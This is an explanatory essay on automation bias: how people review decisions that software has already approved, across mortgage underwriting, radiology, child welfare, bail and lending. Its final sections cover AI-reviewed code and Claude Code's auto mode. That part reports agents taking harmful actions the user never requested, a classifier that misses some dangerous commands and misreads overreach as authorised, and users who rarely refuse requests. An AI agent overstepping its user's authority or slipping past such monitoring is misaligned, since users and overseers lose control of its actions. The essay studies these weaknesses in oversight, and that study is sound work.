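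The outside firms, often Clayton or American Mortgage Consultants, graded each sampled loan from 1 to 3. A 3 meant the loan seriously departed from the guidelines or lacked critical documents. Nomura's staff then read summaries of the results, without opening the loan files, and could order a firm to change a grade. For the large batches, they had the firms change about 40% of the 3s to 2s, which allowed the bank to buy the loans.

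Some of these changes may have been justified. Lenders' guidelines allowed exceptions for borrowers with offsetting strengths, and a reviewer might have overlooked such a strength. But an audit in August 2006 suggests that the grades were already too generous. Of 109 loans graded 1 or 2, seven should have been graded 3, and another 29 lacked the documents to support any grade. The judges found no evidence that Nomura changed its reviews afterwards.

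Even with the overrides, Nomura rejected an average of 15.2% of the loans it sampled, about twice the rate that one of its managers called typical. It could have checked more loans from the same sellers, but it never enlarged a sample. Suppose the bank samples 400 loans from a batch of 1,000 and rejects 15% of them, or 60. If the other 600 are only half as likely to be defective, the batch still contains 45 bad loans that nobody has reviewed.

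The court held that Nomura and its co-defendant, RBS, had falsely told buyers that lenders made the loans "generally in accordance with the underwriting criteria". It upheld an order for the defendants to refund about $806 million in exchange for the securities.

The outside reviewers had found many of the defects, but Nomura weakened their review by limiting what they saw and overruling their findings. The judges mentioned no automated approval when they described the overrides, so the case shows that human checks could fail badly without one. It fits the view that refusals were costly, since each rejected loan left the bank with less to sell, but it doesn't support blaming automated approvals.

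Reviewers and buyers also relied on earlier approvals by others. RBS was responsible for selling four of the seven securities but did no review of its own for two of them. Freddie Mac's staff had rated the lender ResMAE "Marginal" in 2004 and advised colleagues to "Proceed with Caution". ResMAE later supplied about 78% of the loans in one of the seven pools. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's securities traders did not see individual loan files and relied on Nomura's written assurances that the loans met the guidelines. The judges thought this was reasonable for an investor, and it may have been, but it left the buyers depending on a check that the seller had weakened.

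### Lenders that are stricter than the program

More recent data show that lenders can still apply their own standards after an automated approval. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2021), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, studied nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019. They mainly studied racial discrimination, but their data included the program's recommendation and the lender's decision on each application. The table applies their refusal rates to the number of applications in each group.

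| Program's recommendation | Applications | Lender approved | Lender refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 8.37 million | 7.79 million | 578,000 (6.9%) |
| Reject | 572,000 | 227,000 | 346,000 (60.4%) |

When lenders departed from the program's decision, they were about two and a half times as likely to refuse an application it had accepted as to approve one it had rejected. The program had accepted over 60% of all the applications that lenders refused. Many lenders had "overlays", their own requirements on top of the program's, such as a higher credit score or larger savings.

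Some of these refusals happened because the program had accepted facts that turned out to be wrong or incomplete, not because reviewers applied stricter standards. A lender might have been unable to verify the applicant's income, or an appraiser might have valued the house at less than expected. Human checks are meant to catch such problems, and these refusals show that checking continued after an "accept".

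We can't tell from these figures whether the program's approval influenced anyone. Lenders refused 6.9% of the applications it accepted, but they might have refused 10% without seeing its recommendation. The figures are also weak evidence about 2005, because lenders had since learned how much a bad loan could cost them. According to MGIC, demands that sellers buy back defective mortgages rose from $7.3 billion in 2008 to $34 billion in 2010. That experience would give a lender good reason to add its own requirements, though Bhutta and colleagues did not test this explanation.

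A July 2017 change to Desktop Underwriter shows more about what people do when a program's rules loosen. Before then, the program approved only about half of applications with debt-to-income ratios above 45%, partly because Fannie Mae had added restrictions to compensate for unreliable data. When Fannie Mae removed them, the program's approval rate for these applications rose to about the same level as for others. Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, used the change to see whether lenders followed.

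Mortgage standards loosened at least partly through the rules. Rahman estimated that lenders' approval rates would be five percentage points higher in a county where every application went through Desktop Underwriter than in a county where none did. The effect was larger where more lenders relied on selling their loans, and where more of them let borrowers complete an application without dealing with a person. It was smaller where there were more loan officers for each applicant.

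The effect may be smaller because people who deal with borrowers learn things that aren't in the program's data, and so rely on it less. But loan officers also help applicants gather documents and can help those who are rejected get a manual review. Where there were many loan officers, more of these applicants may already have been getting loans before 2017, leaving less room for approvals to rise. The smaller effect therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people were resisting the looser rules.

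Reviewers who followed the program seem to have been right to do so in this case. Rahman found no increase in serious payment problems over two years among the borrowers who benefited, even in areas where unemployment rose most. But the program had better data than before the crash, and a lender in 2005 could not have relied on such data.

### The comparison that would separate the two

The effect of looser rules is easier to establish than the effect of an automated "accept" on a reviewer, because loan records show how much people borrowed but not what an underwriter would have decided without the program. To measure the effect on reviewers, researchers would need comparable underwriters to judge the same files, some with the program's verdict and some without it.

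Both groups of underwriters would also need the same written rules. Otherwise, an underwriter who did not see the verdict might refuse a borrower with a 50% debt-to-income ratio only because the old manual did not allow it. The researchers would then mistake a difference in rules for a difference in judgement. If the two groups caught defects equally well, the looser rules would be the better explanation for any additional bad loans.

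None of the studies described here contains such a comparison for 1995 to 2008. Freddie Mac's test of its underwriters against its scorecard comes closest, because it recorded human and automated verdicts on the same loans. But the underwriters seem to have worked without seeing the program's verdict, so the test doesn't show how they would have judged the loans after seeing it. The government's expert in the Countrywide case reviewed loans years later, for a trial, so that review is a poor guide to how an underwriter would have treated them in 2007.

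Researchers could use the files of the firms that graded loans for banks such as Nomura, if those files also recorded which loans an automated system had accepted. They could compare how often the original underwriters missed the same kind of defect in loans the system had accepted and in loans underwritten by hand. This comparison would be weaker than an experiment, because lenders did not choose at random which loans to underwrite by hand, but it would use decisions that people made at the time, with real money at stake.

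## Do professionals defer when the stakes are real?

Mortgage records do not show how an automated "accept" affected an underwriter's judgement, so the evidence has to come from experiments and other professions. Many of the experiments used students or people recruited online, who lost nothing by approving a wrong answer. Underwriters and doctors might take more care. If they do, the automation bias found in experiments could be largely due to whom researchers recruited.

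Professionals know more about the task than volunteers do, and they usually have more to lose from a mistake. A study can include one of these differences without the other. For example, a radiologist who reads old scans for an experiment has the knowledge, but a wrong reading won't harm a patient.

### Are paid volunteers the problem?

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) make a good case for the objection in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, which reviews studies of AI systems that give reasons for their output. Nine of the studies found automation bias. Four did not, and in all four, experts were doing their own kind of work.

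Five of the studies that found the bias used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, who judged, for example, whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave experts tasks outside their jobs, such as labelling medical articles by topic. The other three gave experts familiar work and found much weaker evidence of bias. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that online workers do the bare minimum because they want to finish quickly and have no stake in the answer.

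But most of the studies that found the bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging something in front of them and gives them more reason to rely on an AI. Experts may also do better because of their knowledge rather than their motivation. In the emissions experiment, volunteers missed most of the errors that took specialist knowledge to spot, and a small bonus did not help.

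The survey's counts are also rough. Its three groups of studies that found bias add up to ten, not nine, and one study appears twice in the list. Studies of experts tend to be small, so some that found no bias may have missed it. Only 12 of the 41 papers in the survey tested the experts whom the system was meant to help.

### The recruiters who were not recruiters

Volunteers can easily be misdescribed as professionals when a study is reported, as happened with a widely reported hiring experiment from the University of Washington. Norton (2026) describes it in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, but the participants were 528 American volunteers from Prolific, another website for paid online tasks, who earned $8.65 each. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) correctly calls them "people".

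In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave the volunteers four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other racial group. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which let the researchers discard the choices of people who were not paying attention. Each volunteer chose first without an AI and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

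For high-status jobs, volunteers without an AI chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time. That figure rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. Even volunteers who thought the recommendations were poor followed them to a large extent. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference, though many volunteers had only a little.

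The volunteers followed the AI very closely, but it did not lead them to accept anyone unsuitable. They had to choose between equally good candidates, so following a recommendation had no downside for them and spared them an arbitrary choice. The harm appears only when many such ties are all decided the same way. Unlike an underwriter who approves a loan despite a forged pay slip, the volunteers were not overlooking evidence against the person they accepted.

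Some evidence comes from Dell'Acqua's experiment, in which real recruiters blindly followed a good program's recommendations. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which experienced recruiters who said they were sceptical of AI could still accept its inconsistent recommendations.

### Radiologists and wrong ratings

Radiologists rate each mammogram on a standard scale of how suspicious it looks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 old mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten scans, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

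| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the scans that had a wrong suggestion. This suggests that the effect is not limited to uninformed volunteers.

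It is less clear how many of these errors the suggestions caused, because the study did not compare the results with those of radiologists working without the AI, as Diagnostic Imaging reported. Radiologists might have got some of the 12 scans wrong anyway, especially any on the border between two ratings. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. Since 30% of its later suggestions were wrong, the radiologists had plenty of chances to notice that it was unreliable, and a more accurate system might have misled them more.

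*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a British experiment, provides the missing comparison between readings with and without AI, and comes closer to a first-pass approval. It tested ten readers from the national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms unaided, then read the same ones six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the scans. The typical reader caught about ten of those 14 cancers unaided (71%), but only between five and six with the AI (39%).

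An AI that leaves a cancer unmarked has in effect passed that part of the scan. The readers had shown that they could find many of these cancers, so the difficulty of seeing them doesn't fully explain the misses. Eye tracking showed that the readers' eyes paused slightly less often on these scans with the AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' view that the readers searched less hard. But a 6% drop in pauses is small next to a 45% drop in detection. The readers may also have looked at the right place and taken in less, as Cymek and colleagues suspected of the students checking circuit boards.

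### False alarms and false reassurance

The same readers did better on 14 scans of healthy women that the AI had falsely marked, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% when they worked unaided. Hall takes this as a sign that their scepticism towards the AI's alarms was well judged.

The readers may instead have been following the AI. It displayed any mark with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100, so a mark could come with a fairly reassuring score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal scan on which the AI put three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly recalled the woman when working unaided, but only two did with the AI.

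The order of the readings is another possible explanation, since everyone worked unaided first. If the readers had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. A group that read the scans twice without the AI would have shown whether this happened.

Other evidence suggests that experience protects people better against false alarms. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists were much more likely than very experienced ones to follow ratings that were too high. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar result for brain scans on which an AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only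 seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. These samples are very small, however.

A false alarm is easier to correct than a miss because it marks a spot that an expert can examine and recognise as a harmless variation. When the AI misses something, the reader has to search the whole image to find it. A wrong approval is also a miss, so experts who are good at dismissing a program's false alarms may still be poor at catching the defects it passes.

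AI marks can still improve reading overall. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This shift helps them find cancers the AI has marked but makes them more likely to miss those it hasn't. The British test included far more AI failures than a clinic would see, so it measures the effect of those failures but can't show whether the AI does more harm than good.

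None of these experiments put a patient at risk. The German screening study involved real decisions, and its results on scans tagged "normal" point in the same direction, though they are based on few cancers.

### Child-welfare scores that a fault made wrong

A software fault in Pennsylvania created a better test of whether professionals defer when the stakes are real. Call workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scored each family's risk from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

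The county later found that the program had miscalculated some scores, often because a database had wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports, leaving out those that the law required the county to investigate, and compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed and correct scores.

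Workers used the program. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but afterwards they chose more high-risk cases and fewer low-risk ones. They also seem to have noticed many of its mistakes. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others.

When the program wrongly flagged a case for mandatory investigation, workers investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all cases it flagged this way. So they resisted some false alarms even though doing so meant asking a supervisor. But below the top range of scores, they were not noticeably better at spotting scores that were too high.

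A score that is too low is the closer parallel to a wrong approval, because both make a dangerous case look safe. The workers did well on these cases, but the county had made it easy for them. They needed permission to ignore a mandatory flag, but not to investigate a family with a low score. An underwriter who doubts an "accept" often needs permission to act on that doubt, but not to approve the application.

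De-Arteaga and colleagues think two other conditions helped. Workers could hear the caller's account and open the original records, where the missing history was still visible. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. People hired later might not have done as well, but the study could not test this.

Workers investigated about the same share of the truly highest-risk cases whatever score they saw. That share averaged 71%, up from 58% before the program arrived. If a misleadingly low score made no difference, something other than the displayed score must have raised the rate for those cases. Workers may have learned from the program which facts to look for in the records. Or, since the fault did not affect cases at random, the families whose scores were wrong may have had long histories that would have worried anyone.

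### Judges who had permission to be lenient

Kentucky's courts offer the clearest field evidence on approvals. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant must pay money bail to leave jail before trial. A points system rated each defendant's risk of committing a new offence or missing court as low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), and judges saw only the category. In June 2011, a new law recommended against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The points system did not change.

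Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. When judges were given a recommendation based on the same risk rating, decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk ones. The recommendation should have changed nothing if judges cared only about the rating.

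The law also required judges to consider the ratings, which some had previously ignored. To account for this, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the rating changed but the recommendation did not. Decisions there suggested that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80% of cases. After correcting for the other cases, she estimated that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had none of the risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a rating.

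Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges some protection from blame. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistake becomes visible only if a released defendant commits a crime or fails to appear in court. Nobody can tell whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have done either. After the law took effect, a judge who released someone could share the blame with the legislature.

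This fits the pressure view, except that Countrywide's managers made refusal harder, whereas Kentucky's recommendation made approval safer for the judges. But the judges may have been deferring to the legislature rather than protecting themselves from blame or trusting a calculation. An approval from a private company's software has less authority than a state law, so it might have a smaller effect. The rise in releases also doesn't show that the judges were making more mistakes, because many of the people they had been jailing were probably safe to release.

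Judges can also follow recommendations that are wrong. Albright and De-Arteaga et al. both describe research on sentencing guidelines which found that errors in calculating the recommended sentence affected the sentences defendants received. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too short, and tended to discount those that were too long.

Reviewers may approve less often when software stops recommending approval. Albright cites a study of US immigration authorities, whose release rate for detainees fell by 50% after their software stopped recommending release. The software's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the missing recommendations may not explain the whole drop.

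### When people reject good advice

Even in Kentucky, judges often did not follow the law's advice. According to McKay, about 90% of cases just before the law had a low or moderate rating, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail. A 50% increase would bring that share to about 48%, so judges still set money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law advised against it.

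The American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that reforms of this kind in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many people were behind bars, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. Bail decisions in Kentucky could still have changed a lot, because a defendant who would have paid bail goes home whether or not the judge requires it.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a program's advice, especially after seeing it make a mistake. It does as much damage as automation bias if the advice is better than the person's own judgement. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than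 if they had overridden it at random.

The judges had information that the algorithm lacked, including whatever they noticed in court, but it did not help most of them. Freddie Mac found something similar when it tested its underwriters against its scorecard. A manager who tries to counter automation bias by urging staff to override more often could therefore make decisions worse.

Overrides can be unfair as well as inaccurate. Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. The child-welfare workers showed no comparable racial difference in how they responded to cases the program rated highest-risk.

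### Credit committees that worked harder

At BancaMia, a Colombian bank, an automated assessment led people to put more work into each case. The bank makes small loans, averaging under $1,300, to businesses that rarely have audited accounts. A loan officer visits the business, estimates its sales and brings an application to a committee that includes the branch manager. If the committee cannot decide, it refers the case to a regional manager or sends the officer back for more information, and both are expensive.

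Paravisini and Schoar ran a four-month trial in eight branches (*The Incentive Effect of Scores*, 2015). When a committee began discussing an application, a computer randomly chose one of three procedures. The committee either decided without a credit score, saw the score at once, or made a provisional decision that it could change after seeing the score. The score was based only on information already in the file.

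Committees normally spent 4.7 minutes on an application and left 11% of applications undecided. When they had scores, they spent 16% longer, and the share left undecided fell by more than 40%. The extra time went mainly to applications that were already slow to assess, which suggests the committees were working on hard cases rather than just discussing the score.

Among committees that made a provisional decision before seeing the score, about three-quarters of the increase in decisions had already happened by then, and they almost never reversed a decision after seeing it. So the score mattered mostly because committees knew it was coming. Paravisini and Schoar cannot say exactly why. Members may have wanted to avoid looking foolish when compared with the score, or felt safer deciding when they could later point to it.

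The extra decisions did not lead to more defaults. When the researchers compared the trial branches with similar branches elsewhere, they found that introducing scores reduced defaults and made loans more profitable. By the third month, committees were deciding on applications without scores as often as on those with scores, perhaps because they had learned to predict the scores.

This is the opposite of what social loafing would predict, but the committee saw a score, not an approval. Its members still had to turn the score into a decision, and their bonuses depended on whether borrowers paid. They might have stopped talking sooner if the screen had displayed "approved".

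### What separates the good results from the bad

The studies differ in too many ways for any single condition to explain the pattern. The table shows who was deciding real cases and how closely the machine's output resembled a first-pass approval.

| Study | Decisions | Machine's output | What people did | Bearing on approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Volunteers, invented candidates | Interview or not | Followed it between equals | Partly direct, but with no defect to catch |
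| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists, old scans | A rating | Often followed wrong ones | By analogy |
| Taib and colleagues | Screening readers, old scans | Marks on suspicious areas | Missed more unmarked cancers | Close, since no mark suggests no cancer |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Call workers, real families | A risk score | Set aside many wrong scores | By analogy |
| Albright | Judges, real defendants | Advice to release without money bail | Followed it more, but often refused | Direct |
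| Angelova and colleagues | Judges, real defendants | Release or detain | Overrode it, mostly for the worse | Direct for "release" |
| Paravisini and Schoar | Committees, real loans | A risk score | Worked longer and decided more | By analogy |

Real stakes do not reliably produce good review. The call workers and the judges both made serious decisions about real people. The workers corrected many of the program's mistakes, but most of the judges who overrode an algorithm made the decisions worse. Extra information does not explain the difference either, since both groups had some.

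The kind of mistake may explain the difference. The child-welfare program used incorrect data, and workers could find the correct data in the records. The judges mostly had to predict how someone would behave by weighing many facts at once, which a statistical model usually does better. The same distinction applies in mortgage lending, where an underwriter can check a pay slip but cannot easily tell that the program has given too much weight to a borrower's savings.

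Feedback also differs between these jobs. Judges hear about released defendants who commit crimes but never about jailed defendants who would have committed none, which encourages judges to refuse release. Countrywide's specialists seldom heard about the defects they had missed, which encouraged approval. Reviewers could therefore resist the same "accept" recommendation too much in one workplace and too little in another.

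Time per case fits the pattern less well. The hiring volunteers had about a minute for each qualified résumé, and the British readers typically took 25 to 34 seconds for each set of mammograms. Child-welfare workers had time to look through the records. But the Colombian committees took only about five minutes per loan and still worked harder once they had scores. None of these studies varied the time available. In the pathology experiment, which did, a ten-second countdown made the experts rely on the AI only slightly more.

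The form of the output seems to affect decisions separately from the information in it. Kentucky's judges had the same risk ratings before and after the law, but their decisions changed when a recommendation was added. A lender that replaced "accept" with a risk score might therefore get more independent decisions from its underwriters, even if the score contained no new information. But the Kentucky study measured how often judges agreed to release people, not how well they distinguished dangerous defendants from safe ones. It shows that an approval can shift a professional's decision threshold when the stakes are real, but not whether it also makes the professional worse at recognizing a bad case.

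## Do the same effects appear when people review AI work that another AI has passed?

In the mortgage, medical and court cases, software assessed people or records about them. AI systems now also produce much of the work that needs reviewing, and a second AI often checks it before a person does. A programmer may approve code that an AI reviewer has already commented on. Someone using an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as editing files and running commands, may let a classifier decide which of the agent's actions are safe. A company may ask people to rate a model's answers after another model has labelled or criticised them, then train its next model on the ratings.

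Researchers know most about these effects in code review. The figures on agents come largely from a company that sells an agent, and the closest experiments on ratings did not train a model.

### Code that an AI has already reviewed

A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code. After a developer or an AI agent submits one, automated tests usually run first. An AI reviewer then reads the change and posts a summary or comments on particular lines. The human reviewer sees the change alongside this feedback and approves it, asks for revisions or rejects it. After an approval, someone merges the change into the main program.

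Automated checks were screening code for human reviewers long before AI reviewers existed. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams came to require that a change build correctly and pass its tests before anyone read it. A passed test is easier to interpret than an AI reviewer's lack of comment on a line, because a person can look up what the test checked.

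Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how people use an automated review. They planted 48 defects in 12 short programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The developers started some reviews from scratch and others from a review by ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, which was far weaker than current models. They started the rest from a review that listed every planted defect, which the researchers had prepared themselves but described to developers as automated.

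| Starting point | Planted defects already listed | Planted defects in the final review (median) | Issues reported (average) | Different lines commented on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 50% | 7.7 | 484 |
| ChatGPT's review | 42% on average | 50% | 11.8 | 371 |
| Complete review | 100% | 100% | 9.6 | 407 |

Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised, so their reviews were longer. But the extra issues were mostly minor, and the developers found no more of the planted defects than those working alone, who found half. If they had also found half of the defects ChatGPT missed, they would have reported about 71% of all the defects instead of 50%.

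The defects ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to see, which would explain part of this shortfall. However, the developers who started from ChatGPT's review commented on a narrower range of lines, mostly ones it had already mentioned. This fits the idea that a first verdict affects where a reviewer looks for evidence.

The developers saved no time, even with the complete review, because they had to work out what each comment meant and check it against the code. They were also no more confident in their reviews. They seem to have spent their effort on the machine's comments instead of their own search, which is different from paying less attention. The experiment was small, with 24 reviews for each starting point, and the longest program had 528 lines.

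On public projects, the human part of a review is often very short. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. When an AI agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents did the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases, and a person then added a single short comment. One project merged a change after a person commented, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me". *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that 85% to 87% of reviews started by AI agents ended after the first comment. A short exchange can still be careful, since a person may read a change closely and have nothing to add.

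Zhong and colleagues conclude that reviews led by agents were often faster but not better. Both findings depend heavily on how they measured speed and quality. They measured speed in days per thousand lines of code, and agents tended to be involved in larger changes, so a review that took just as long could count as faster. Their main sign of lower quality was that a single reviewer handled at least half of an author's pull requests. This was true of 16% of human-only reviews and 53% of those involving agents. But a project that has one AI tool review everything will meet that definition however good the reviews are.

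Developers describe themselves as careful. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% said they check whether AI comments on a pull request are valid. Most of the 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human ones, and they were more likely to withhold approval if they remained unsure. That survey covered code an AI had written, not code an AI had approved. People may also act differently from what they say, as the pilots who faced a false fire warning did. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists automation bias and fatigue among reviewers as subjects for future experiments and field studies.

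### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before | After |
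|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. A typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. Commented human review therefore did not shrink, but it did not keep up with the number of pull requests. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and because the total had tripled, their number grew about ninefold.

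These changes could have happened without an AI's approval swaying anyone. Reviewers had twice as much to read and a public target to meet, and they may have had time for only three careful reviews a month. But if the new pull requests needed comments as often as the old ones, each reviewer should have commented on about six a month. Either people were letting more problems through, or the AI reviewers had already raised the obvious ones. He and colleagues could not separate these explanations because the workload, the target and the AI reviews all arrived within months of each other.

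People at the company did not approve code just because an AI had written it. After the target was set, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. This supports the view that reviewers could safely look less closely. But a developer reverses a change only after someone notices the problem, and these measures miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically after an AI review, so those changes involved no human judgement that the AI could influence.

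*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects at 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among "fleet operators", who run many agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These contributors therefore already received less review than most before such tools were in use.

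### Permission to act

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests. The later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

An approval rate of 97% could be sensible if nearly all the requests were harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they were willing to refuse. But people can dislike a plan for many reasons, while most routine commands contain nothing to object to.

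A better test needs commands known to be dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The wearing-down view predicts this decline, which happened within a single session. No machine had approved the commands beforehand, so a long run of harmless requests was apparently enough to cause it. But the testers were not working on their own projects and may not have cared what happened to the test system. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so they could have become less willing to refuse commands in general, worse at telling harmful commands from harmless ones, or both.

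In auto mode, now the default for many users, software makes most of these decisions:

1. The agent can read files and do other things that change nothing without asking. It can also use any narrow permissions the user has granted in advance.
2. It can edit files inside the project, where the user can review the edits later.
3. A classifier, which is itself a Claude model, assesses everything else. It makes a quick decision first, and reconsiders more carefully only if that decision was to block the action.
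4. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, return the decision to the user.

The user therefore never sees most of the actions the classifier has approved, much as Countrywide's underwriters in the mid-1990s never saw the loans CLUES had accepted. When a request reaches the user, it usually concerns an action the classifier refused, so the user has no approval to defer to.

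The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test, or 89%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it caught (15%). They hadn't seen its verdicts, so they weren't deferring to it; the commands it missed were also harder for people to catch. Having a tester review the commands the classifier passed would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

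A user might add more in practice. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. An attentive user could correct that mistake, knowing what they meant. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

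Anthropic's field comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, and the company has an interest in showing that its product is safe. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

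Many users had stopped reviewing before the default changed. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. These users chose to stop reviewing, whereas at Full Spectrum managers took the underwriter out of the process. They may not have stopped supervising altogether. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. That could be a sensible way to use limited attention, provided they notice when something is going wrong.

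### Checking an answer the AI has already given

AI companies train models partly by having people rate their answers, then making the models more likely to produce answers like the highly rated ones. This becomes difficult when the questions are too hard for the raters. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that would let a weaker judge supervise a stronger model. Many of these methods show the judge an AI's label, criticism or argument alongside the answer.

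*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people judge when they know the AI's answer. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 online volunteers each answered four questions, discussed them with a chatbot and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by copying the answers the chatbot gave when the researchers asked it directly. Where those direct answers were wrong, the volunteers' final answers were right in 72 of 192 cases (38%), which is worse than guessing. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

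The conversation moved the volunteers more towards the chatbot's original answer when that answer was right, multiplying their odds in its favour by about 4.5, compared with 2.2 when it was wrong. Half of the volunteers had first read arguments the AI had written for both possible answers. This group moved less towards the chatbot's answer and was more accurate when that answer was wrong, but was no more accurate overall.

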